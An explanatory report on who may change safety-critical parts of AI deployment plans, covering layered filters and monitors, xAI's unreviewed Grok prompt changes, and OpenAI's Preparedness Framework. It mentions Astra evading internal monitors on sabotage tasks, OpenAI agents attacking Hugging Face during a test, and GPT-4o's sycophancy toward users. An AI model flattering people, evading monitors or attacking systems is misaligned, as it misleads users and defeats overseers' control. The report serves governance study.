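# Who may change the safety-critical parts of an AI deployment plan, and what review should apply

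## What a deployment plan contains and why changes to it need control

Deployment means putting an AI system into operational use. The deployment plan is the set of decisions, in one document or several, on who may use the system, for what, and under which safeguards (measures meant to prevent or limit harm). According to Aviso Consultancy's summary of the relevant control, ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, calls for a documented plan and a check before release that the system meets its requirements. At the large AI laboratories, these decisions tend to be spread across a safety framework (the company's published policy on which risks it tests for, which safeguards it requires and who decides), the system card that accompanies a model, usage policies and configuration files.

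Plans also change once a system is in use. OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the model's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). Safeguards that suit a chat window may not suit an agent that runs around the clock. The rules on who may propose, assess, approve, record and reverse changes to a plan are called change control.

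### The parts of a plan

A deployment plan first sets out who may use the system and for what. Providers limit access, and their usage policies or licences forbid certain applications. Many also release in stages, so that problems can be found with a small group of users before everyone has access. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) recommend similar limits inside the companies, because the most advanced systems are used there before anyone outside sees them.

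The system prompt is the standing text that an operator gives a language model before any user's message. It can set the model's role, its tone and the topics it should avoid. Anyone with permission to edit it can change a product's behaviour in minutes, without retraining the model. Stix and colleagues count prompts as part of the AI system because they strongly influence what the system can do.

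Filters screen what goes into the model and what comes out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, rates them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. Monitoring tracks behaviour over a longer period. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of all the work in which Astra uses tools for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitoring system can pause or end an activity. An alarm protects people only if it leads to a response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, calls for every monitor to have a defined assumption to check, a signal, a threshold, a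 response with a deadline, and a person or body with authority to resolve the event.

Human approval means that a person must confirm an action before the system carries it out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this safeguard is limited because people tend to trust automated output without enough scrutiny and because they decide slowly. An emergency stop button helps little if the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a sudden stop can itself cause harm, for instance when a robot is supporting a person. A plan therefore has to define a safe stop for each task and specify who may order one.

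### What makes a part safety-critical

A part of the plan is safety-critical when the claim that the system is safe enough depends on it. Before the release, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That claim is about the model with its safeguards on, so it does not apply to the same model without them.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting company during a cybersecurity evaluation, illustrates the difference. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off at the time, as part of the testing procedure. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards would have prevented the attack, though it is judging its own product. If OpenAI is right, a different configuration would have kept the test from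 becoming a real intrusion.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every deployment claim to a particular system version, task, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. A claim can lapse without any visible failure, for example when the model is retrained or when new users, tools or authority policies are introduced. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, treat thresholds, interfaces and oversight workflows as parts of the system that can, when revised, alter its outputs or what those outputs mean to the user. On this view, halving the number of human reviewers changes the system even if the code stays the same. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise appropriate mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle", according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

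The importance of one part of a deployment plan can change with the condition of the others. OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. If monitoring catches less, the claim that the deployment is safe must depend more on isolation and access limits. Anyone who proposes relaxing the isolation a year later needs to know that, and might not learn it from the plan's paragraph on isolation.

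### Four acts and the people who can perform them

People who argue about who "changed the safeguards" often confuse four different acts. The table illustrates each act with the same hypothetical safeguard, a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens.

| Act | What happens to the filter | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a safeguard | An engineer lowers its sensitivity | An employee with edit rights; a customer, within the settings the provider leaves open; an AI agent with write access |
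| Overriding a recommendation | Reviewers advise against the lower setting and an executive orders it anyway | Whoever holds the final decision: a chief executive, a board, a minister |
| Waiving a requirement | The rules still demand the filter, but one research partner may work without it for 90 days | The person or body that the rules name, such as a risk committee or a military waiver board |
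| Rewriting the rules | The company deletes the filter from its safety framework | The owner of the rules: a board or chief executive for a company's framework, a legislature, ministry or regulator for public rules |

A user might notice the same weaker filter in every row, but each kind of change leaves the rules and records in a different state. After an unauthorised change, the rules still stand and someone has broken them. An override should leave the rejected recommendation on file for others to read, and when a waiver expires, the requirement applies again. After a rewrite, the weaker filter complies with the rules, so an auditor who checks only for compliance will find the company compliant. The template safety framework from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, allows release only if the corresponding risk counts as acceptable. A chief executive who releases a model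 that the assessors consider too risky has overridden them. If the chief executive instead raises the threshold for acceptable risk, the rule itself has been rewritten, and the next model will pass without an override.

All four acts can also make a plan stricter. For example, an executive can hold back a model that the specialists have cleared, and a minister can impose a limit that no engineer asked for.

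Authority to decide on a change, competence to assess it and access to make it are three different things. An engineer with a password can make a change without having the other two. Some companies assign the decision according to the level of risk. In the framework of the chipmaker NVIDIA, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, engineering teams document the results for low-risk models, a business unit leader must approve at the fourth of five risk levels, and an independent committee must approve at the fifth. Stix and colleagues propose that a technical team run the evaluations and write a report, and that a separate board make the decision, consulting outside experts if it is unsure. They concede that the board's strength depends on how well it is protected from people who can overrule or disband it.

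The AI system also belongs on the list of actors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that may propose new skills for itself but may not alter its security tests or widen its own permissions. The principle that whoever proposes a lasting change should not also approve it applies equally to people.

### What one protective layer is worth

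Most plans rely on defence in depth, which means using several protective layers so that the failure of one does not cause the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares this to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops an infection every time. It is hard to estimate how much protection each layer adds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

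Suppose a chatbot has an input filter that lets through 10% of harmful attempts, an output filter that lets through 5%, and a monitor that lets through 20%. If the three fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get through all of them (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001). Without the output filter, 2% get through (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02), twenty times as many. If the two filters instead have similar blind spots, so that half the attempts that pass the input filter also pass the output filter, 1% get through all three layers (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01), and removing the output filter only doubles that rate.

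| Of 10,000 harmful attempts | Past the input filter | Past the output filter | Past the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, independent failures | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Three layers, filters with shared blind spots | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| No output filter, either case | 1,000 | (none in place) | 200 |

The output filter misses 500 attempts in 10,000, or 5%, in both cases, but with shared blind spots the input filter has already missed all 500. Testing each filter on its own would give 10% and 5% either way. Reading the plan wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because it lists three layers and perhaps their error rates. A manager who calls the output filter redundant may be roughly right or may be about to let through twenty times as much harm, and only someone who measures the layers together can tell which. This is the basic argument for technical review, in which people with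 the relevant expertise assess a proposed change before it takes effect.

Some real layers fail almost independently, while others tend to miss the same actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of fixed pattern-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, such as commands to delete data. Of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence. Each of these two judges missed about half of the actions that the other missed.

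Yang also found that a layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on a strict count, but caught none of the dangerous actions that stacks of three judges had missed. A crude blocklist caught a few of them, although it missed 85.7% of dangerous actions overall. A judge's value also depended on whether a human reviewed its referrals. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch. In a plan without a human reviewer, those 47 referrals would stop nothing. The study is a single-author preprint and no attacker in it adapted to the defences, so its percentages will not transfer to other systems, and the gap between the two kinds of pair is the more useful result.

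Other work supports this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a preprint by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among five AI-written versions of a program improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. Their theoretical and tentative comparison of seven techniques for making models safe suggests that many weaknesses are common to several of them.

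*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that layers rest on partly independent observations, models and authority. Engineers are most likely to leave out authority. Three filters built on different principles still share a point of failure if one person can switch them all off.

### The case against mandatory review

Review takes time, and delay can reduce safety as well as cost money, since a repair to a leaking filter may wait in the same queue as a new feature. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a halt to updates because a system that never changes becomes less suited to a changing world. They also reject telling users about every change, because users would miss the important ones. A review board with hundreds of requests a week would have much the same problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* accepts targeted tests for minor changes and reserves re-evaluation of the whole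 system for major ones, and regulated industries have their own criteria for sorting changes by risk. Delay and overload are strong reasons not to review every change in full, but weaker reasons not to review the removal of a safety-critical layer, which should be rare.

Specialists can also be wrong. A reviewer who judged by solo accuracy, the usual measure, would have welcomed Yang's cloud rules, which would have added no protection against the leaks that mattered. Reviewers also have reason to lean towards caution, because people blame them for harms they allowed and seldom notice benefits they blocked. Those benefits can be real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that action against suspicious users can hinder useful safety research, and OpenAI acknowledges, according to Campus Technology, that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work. Dung and Mai call the burden of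 keeping a system safe a "safety tax", and observe that a higher tax creates a stronger incentive to proceed without the safety measures. Reviewers who never agree to drop a burdensome safeguard may lead their colleagues to bypass review.

The objection from accountability is more fundamental. A specialist can estimate that a change will raise the share of attacks that succeed from 1% to 2%, but measurement does not settle whether a hospital's or an army's need for the system justifies that increase. That depends on their aims. The EU code leaves room for this judgement. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies must decide whether the risks they have identified are "acceptable" before they go ahead. Voters can dismiss a government and shareholders can replace a board, but neither can dismiss the engineer who ran the tests. This is a good reason to deny specialists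 a veto, but a much weaker reason to decide without hearing them, because a minister who believes the starting figure is 0.1% when it is 1% is not weighing the actual choice.

Finally, an emergency may leave no time for any of this. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* puts stabilising the situation and protecting people ahead of finding causes, and recommends validation before the system returns to service. That order works well for a shutdown, which the operator can usually reverse after review. But an emergency can also be a reason to switch a safeguard off, for example to give defenders a capability during an attack that the plan withholds from them. The leader may be right to do this, but harm done while the safeguard is off may be impossible to undo, which is a reason for a short time limit and a review as soon as there is time.

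## xAI's Grok: changes to a chatbot's instructions without review

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that his rocket company SpaceX bought in early 2026. It answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network. Three times in 2025, a change to Grok's instructions produced behaviour that the company then disowned. According to xAI, two of the changes were made without approval. The third came with a software update.

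### Why a system prompt is easy to change

A system prompt is ordinary text that the operator's software puts in front of each conversation. It is separate from the numbers that training sets inside the model, so an engineer can edit it without retraining. The model processes the prompt again for every reply, so an edit takes effect at once. Developers usually test a new model before they release it, but editing the prompt leaves the model unchanged, so a company that tests only new models will not test the new prompt.

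Reviewers need to test a prompt change as well as read it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. The effects of an instruction can therefore surprise its author. A reviewer can catch many of these effects by asking the model the same few hundred questions under the old and new prompts and comparing the answers, which takes much less computation than retraining.

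The same ease helps when something goes wrong, because engineers can take a bad prompt out as fast as they put it in.

### February 2025: an employee who asked no one

In late February 2025, users found that the search instructions for Grok 3, then xAI's newest model, included the words "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credits the screenshots of the instructions to a user known as Wyatt Walls.

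Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder who led engineering, confirmed that the line was real. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that an employee who thought the change would help had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed" xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and The Decoder (2025) reported the reversal on 23 February. It is unclear how long the line had been live by then.

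Babuschkin blamed the employee's judgement. His account also implies that one person could change a live product's instructions without anyone else's approval, and a better grasp of company culture would not have changed that. Users caught the problem because xAI let them see its prompts. This openness had limits, since the prompt also told Grok not to reveal its instructions. Babuschkin described this as a precaution against the instructions appearing in replies by accident.

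### May 2025: a change that skipped code review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. xAI called this "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The statement did not quote the added text or name the person responsible. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* attributes the change to an employee, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved.

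For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. Whoever wrote the instruction presumably did not want it to affect such replies, and testing it on a few dozen everyday questions would probably have exposed the problem. In the same month, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) initially reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was to blame, but NPR later reported that xAI blamed the unauthorised modification for the whole episode.

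This time a check did exist. BetaNews reports xAI's admission that the change had skipped the normal code review, in which a second engineer reads a change before it goes live. The person who made it could evidently get around that step. xAI's response, which IT-Online also reproduces, had three parts:

- The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
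- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up round-the-clock monitoring by staff, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

### July 2025: retired instructions return

The next failure came less than two months later. According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to "an upstream code path" went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. This code runs before the model writes a reply. The update restored retired instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. It stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day.

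During that time, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports xAI's explanation that the retired code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The company did not say who had made the update or whether anyone had reviewed it. It paused Grok's replies, deleted posts, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

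xAI's explanation had competitors. NPR pointed to a recent line in the system prompt itself, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July, and Hall thought the changes to Grok had encouraged the toxic posts. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected an early release of the next model, Grok 4. In Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she predicted that a real fix would probably require retraining. xAI maintained that the cause was independent of the underlying model. Musk, for his part, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

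Outsiders could not settle the matter because they could read the prompt but not the upstream code or the model's test results. xAI released Grok 4 that month without a safety report, Fortune (2025) reported. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results.

None of the three incidents looks like an override, since there is no sign that anyone had asked specialists for advice.

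### How the May promises held up

If xAI's account of what happened in July is right, publishing the prompt could not have exposed the retired instructions, because they reached Grok through other code. Publication could reveal the line about political incorrectness and let people reading GitHub complain about it, but they had no power to block a change.

xAI had promised to review employees' changes to the prompt. In July, a change to other software altered Grok's instructions as a side effect. The review rule may have covered only the prompt file, or a reviewer may have looked at the update and missed this effect. Either way, review should cover the complete text that the model receives after all the software has run. An automatic comparison of that text before and after each update would have shown the old instructions coming back, whichever file they came from.

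Engineers should be able to restore an earlier prompt without waiting for approval when a new one fails, but this is safe only if the company knows which version it last tested, and with which model. The instructions that caused the trouble in July were old ones, so an earlier prompt is not necessarily safe.

Monitoring performed worst. The faulty update ran for 16 hours, through a night and most of a working day, even though xAI had by then promised a round-the-clock team. The May change, which came before that promise, affected replies for only "a few hours". The comparison is rough, since replies about South Africa under baseball posts are unusually easy to notice. Still, in its first response, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly. Users had also raised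 the alarm in February. But users can report an antisemitic post only after Grok has published it.

### Image editing and the safety team

The dispute of early 2026 concerned a product feature. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, Grok gained a feature in late December 2025 that let users alter any image on X, and within hours people were using it to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. The blog is a weak source for the timing, but the abuse itself is better supported. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a global uproar over the use of Grok to "digitally undress people". OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026) reports more than a million sexualised images, but the page is an AI-written summary of news coverage, so the number may be unreliable.

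It remains unclear who approved the function and what testing came before its release. Somebody with authority probably decided to release it, since a new tool for a whole social network is unlikely to be the work of one employee acting alone. That makes the state of xAI's safety staff more relevant here than in the earlier incidents.

In February 2026, The Verge published an account of that staff by two unnamed former employees. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) quotes it at length. One of them, who had left earlier that year, said that xAI had let its safety team go and that little review of the models remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. The other claimed that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. This source also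 said that engineers put changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. If that was still true after May 2025, xAI broke its promise, but "for a long time" is undated and the description may fit only the earlier period.

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led research and safety, left xAI. The organisation chart that Musk posted after a restructuring showed no safety team. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes Musk as saying that the restructuring was meant to "improve speed of execution" and that the company had had to part with some people. By mid-March only two cofounders remained, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). People leave a company after a merger for many reasons, so the number of departures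 is weak evidence about safety.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has since made a related claim in a lawsuit against the company in a California court. He alleges that he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety in developing Grok, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. These are one side's allegations, but they come from a named source and a court can test them, unlike claims made in an anonymous interview.

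### Musk's case against a safety department

On X, thezvi posted quotations from the report, and Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". He called a separate safety department "fake", saying it has no power and exists to calm outsiders. He also said that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team but make the safest car and the safest rocket.

thezvi disputes the facts. Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, he writes, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. (His evidence that Teslas are not the safest cars is much thinner, since it consists of the answers of four chatbots.) He agrees that everyone should take responsibility for safety, but thinks a company needs dedicated staff as well, as it does for security or recruiting.

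Musk has a point about powerless safety departments. A team that cannot delay a release may reassure the public without changing anything, and engineers may take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. But his argument does not address what went wrong at xAI. By Babuschkin's account, the employee who made the February change thought it would help. That employee may have taken responsibility for safety and still reached the wrong conclusion, and no one else had to approve the change. The second person need not belong to a safety department. For most prompt changes, a colleague on the same team with a set of test questions would do, but removing a safeguard against weapons requests should require approval from someone who knows the subject.

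Musk supports some outside review. In July 2026, he proposed that leading AI companies review one another's most advanced models before release and hold a call every few weeks on safety and security (Fortune, 2026). Such a review would examine each new model only once, so it would not catch later edits to the model's prompt.

### What xAI's published rules now require

Six weeks after the July incident, xAI (2025) issued a risk management framework that lists system prompts among its safeguards. xAI uses the prompts to enforce its "basic refusal policy", under which Grok declines requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes, and to instruct its models not to deceive users. So xAI treats the prompt as a safety-critical part of the deployment plan. In December, xAI (2025) revised the framework and stated that it complied with California's new law on advanced AI. A later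 version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

| Version | Who is responsible | When xAI assesses a model | Published limits for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | "Risk owners", whom the text does not identify | No list of events | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on an honesty test |
| December 2025 | Risk owners, who also carry out periodic audits | Before deployment | As in August |
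| June 2026 | Risk owners; the audits no longer appear | Before public release and at least once a year; possibly also after a model update, a serious incident, a riskier use or a material change in the grounds for accepting the risk | Risk tiers, without figures |

No version of xAI's framework says who approves changes to the system prompt, and none repeats the company's May 2025 promise that employees cannot change the prompt without review. The governance section of the 2026 version is a short paragraph about internal structures and compliance reviews that names no person or body. OpenAI at least identifies the advisers who make recommendations and the executives who decide. xAI may well have an unpublished internal rule. The 2026 version does say that employees get only the access their role requires, which reduces the number of people who can edit the prompt, but those people could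 still act alone.

The events that may lead to new tests are a poor fit for prompt changes too. An edited prompt is not an updated model. It could count as a material change in the grounds for accepting a risk, for example if someone deleted the instruction to refuse weapons requests, but somebody would have to notice the deletion first, and even then the framework says only that xAI "may" run an evaluation. The instructions behind the 2025 incidents would probably not have qualified. The framework concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and only the last of these comes close to a chatbot that ignores criticism of its owner. The numerical limits of 2025 had the same gap, since a model could satisfy both and still praise Hitler. (European law has its own test for when a change calls for a new assessment.)

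Responsibility for closing these gaps now lies partly with SpaceX. Its May 2026 securities filing discloses a range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026). WIRED reported on a letter in which critics argued that SpaceX should have to publish a safety and governance plan if xAI keeps developing advanced models. Neither company immediately responded.

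## OpenAI: safety advisers recommend and executives decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies who assesses a risky release and who decides on it, which xAI's framework does not. This is the second version of the framework, which first appeared in December 2023. Internal advisers make a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates accepts or rejects it, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

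### Which releases and changes need a review

The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

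The procedure covers every new frontier model for outside users, as well as agents used only inside the company if they are a large step up in capability. Letting customers retrain an existing model, publishing its weights (the numbers that training sets inside it) or adding a major feature also requires a review if the earlier reports no longer fit. For example, if a manager wants to relax the biology filter on a model at the High level, the change should go back to the advisers because the earlier report relied on that filter. The advisers also settle unclear cases, but only if someone asks them, and a manager who considers a change minor may not ask.

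OpenAI separately lists a change-management process among its security practices for High models. Staff must authorise, document, test and approve changes to systems, and more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. There must also be a way to roll a change back.

### From test results to a decision

The review has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.
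2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a closer study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory work.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
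4. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, request more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendation.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The power to reverse it belongs, in this text, to the full board.

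Leadership means the chief executive, currently Sam Altman, or a person he designates. The framework sets no qualifications for the designee, who could in principle run the product whose release is in question. Leadership accepts the residual risk and makes the final decision on release. It can also decide without the advisory group taking part, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". That worry is reasonable, since advisers who can always ask for one more test could block a release indefinitely. But the clause goes further than it needs to. It lets a chief executive follow the rules without ever hearing from the advisers, when a deadline for their advice would also have prevented a filibuster.

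The advisers also depend on the leadership they advise. Leadership appoints them for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. An adviser who objects often may not get a second term. OpenAI does promise to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary or report a suspected violation. However, the framework does not require anyone to tell the board before a release that leadership has overridden the advisers.

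Executives may rarely overrule the advisers openly, because the standard is so flexible. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, judges the second version clearly better than the first but objects that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, which leaves it "not much of a commitment". Deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk takes judgement, whereas a model either passes or fails a numerical limit such as xAI's 1 in 20 restricted questions. An executive who wants to release a model can therefore dispute the advisers' judgement without breaking any rule.

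The advisory group also reviews proposed changes to the framework itself, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the standard as well as override a recommendation, subject in both cases to the board.

### Urgent cases and reckless rivals

The fast-track procedure speeds up the review without waiving any part of it. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The framework's example is a change in what the company knows about a model's safety, so the procedure seems meant for tightening safeguards. Executives who want to release something quickly do not need the procedure, because they can decide without the group.

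Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

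Suppose OpenAI's filters let through 1% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters let through 20%. OpenAI could argue that moving to 5% would add little danger, because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. The argument has some merit, since a strict filter mostly inconveniences honest users if the harm is available elsewhere. But not all attackers know which model is weakest, and if the rival repairs its filters, attackers could still turn to OpenAI's weakened ones. The condition about overall risk is meant to account for this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether it is met.

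In ordinary reviews, the advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The rules for these reviews do not include the duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, so a competitor's conduct could make a release easier to approve without any announcement.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, three directors and Altman led the committee, and its task was to advise the full board. Altman, as chief executive, therefore helped to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

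The committee gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have contested the plan. They agreed not to after OpenAI made commitments to them, which Delaware set out in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding.

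Under those terms, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may attend meetings of the corporation's board but may not be a member. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

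Whether the committee can stop a release depends on the document. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the committee review decisions but leaves reversing them to the board. The later undertakings let the committee act by itself, and because OpenAI made them to two public officials, Altman cannot remove them by editing a company policy. The committee can halt a release but cannot order one. The practical value of the power to halt depends on what the committee's part-time members learn, and when. If they hear of a dispute only after a launch, the committee can still withdraw the model, but the public will already have been using it.

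### GPT-4o: the testers' doubts and the users' approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 2 May, OpenAI explained what had happened in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, and was unusually frank about the decision to launch.

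Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to a model at length before launch, said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test that measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

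By Sunday 27 April the problem was plain. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. (The prompt that made trouble for xAI served here as the emergency brake.)

The A/B test could not have settled the matter, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. The update had also given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The test was therefore prone to miss the same problem as the training, because both relied on users' approval. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence from a different source.

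The testers had doubts, but OpenAI mentions no formal recommendation against release, so calling this a full override would be too strong. Its post also doesn't name the person who decided. The Safety Advisory Group's procedure was a poor fit for the problem, since it is meant for much more severe harms, such as thousands of deaths, than those of a flattering chatbot. OpenAI had also just narrowed its framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk and said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and other rules.

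OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability, hallucination (confident false statements) and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good and the evidence against the model consists of testers' impressions. It planned to add a test phase for volunteers, give hands-on testing more weight, and create new tests for sycophancy. The promise about blocking launches matters most for authority, because a tester's unease now counts as grounds for stopping a release, though someone else still decides whether those grounds are sufficient.

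### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published an additional document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the older framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks.

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also restores harmful manipulation as a risk category, which the Preparedness Framework had dropped a year earlier. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers to address such risks by monitoring after release.

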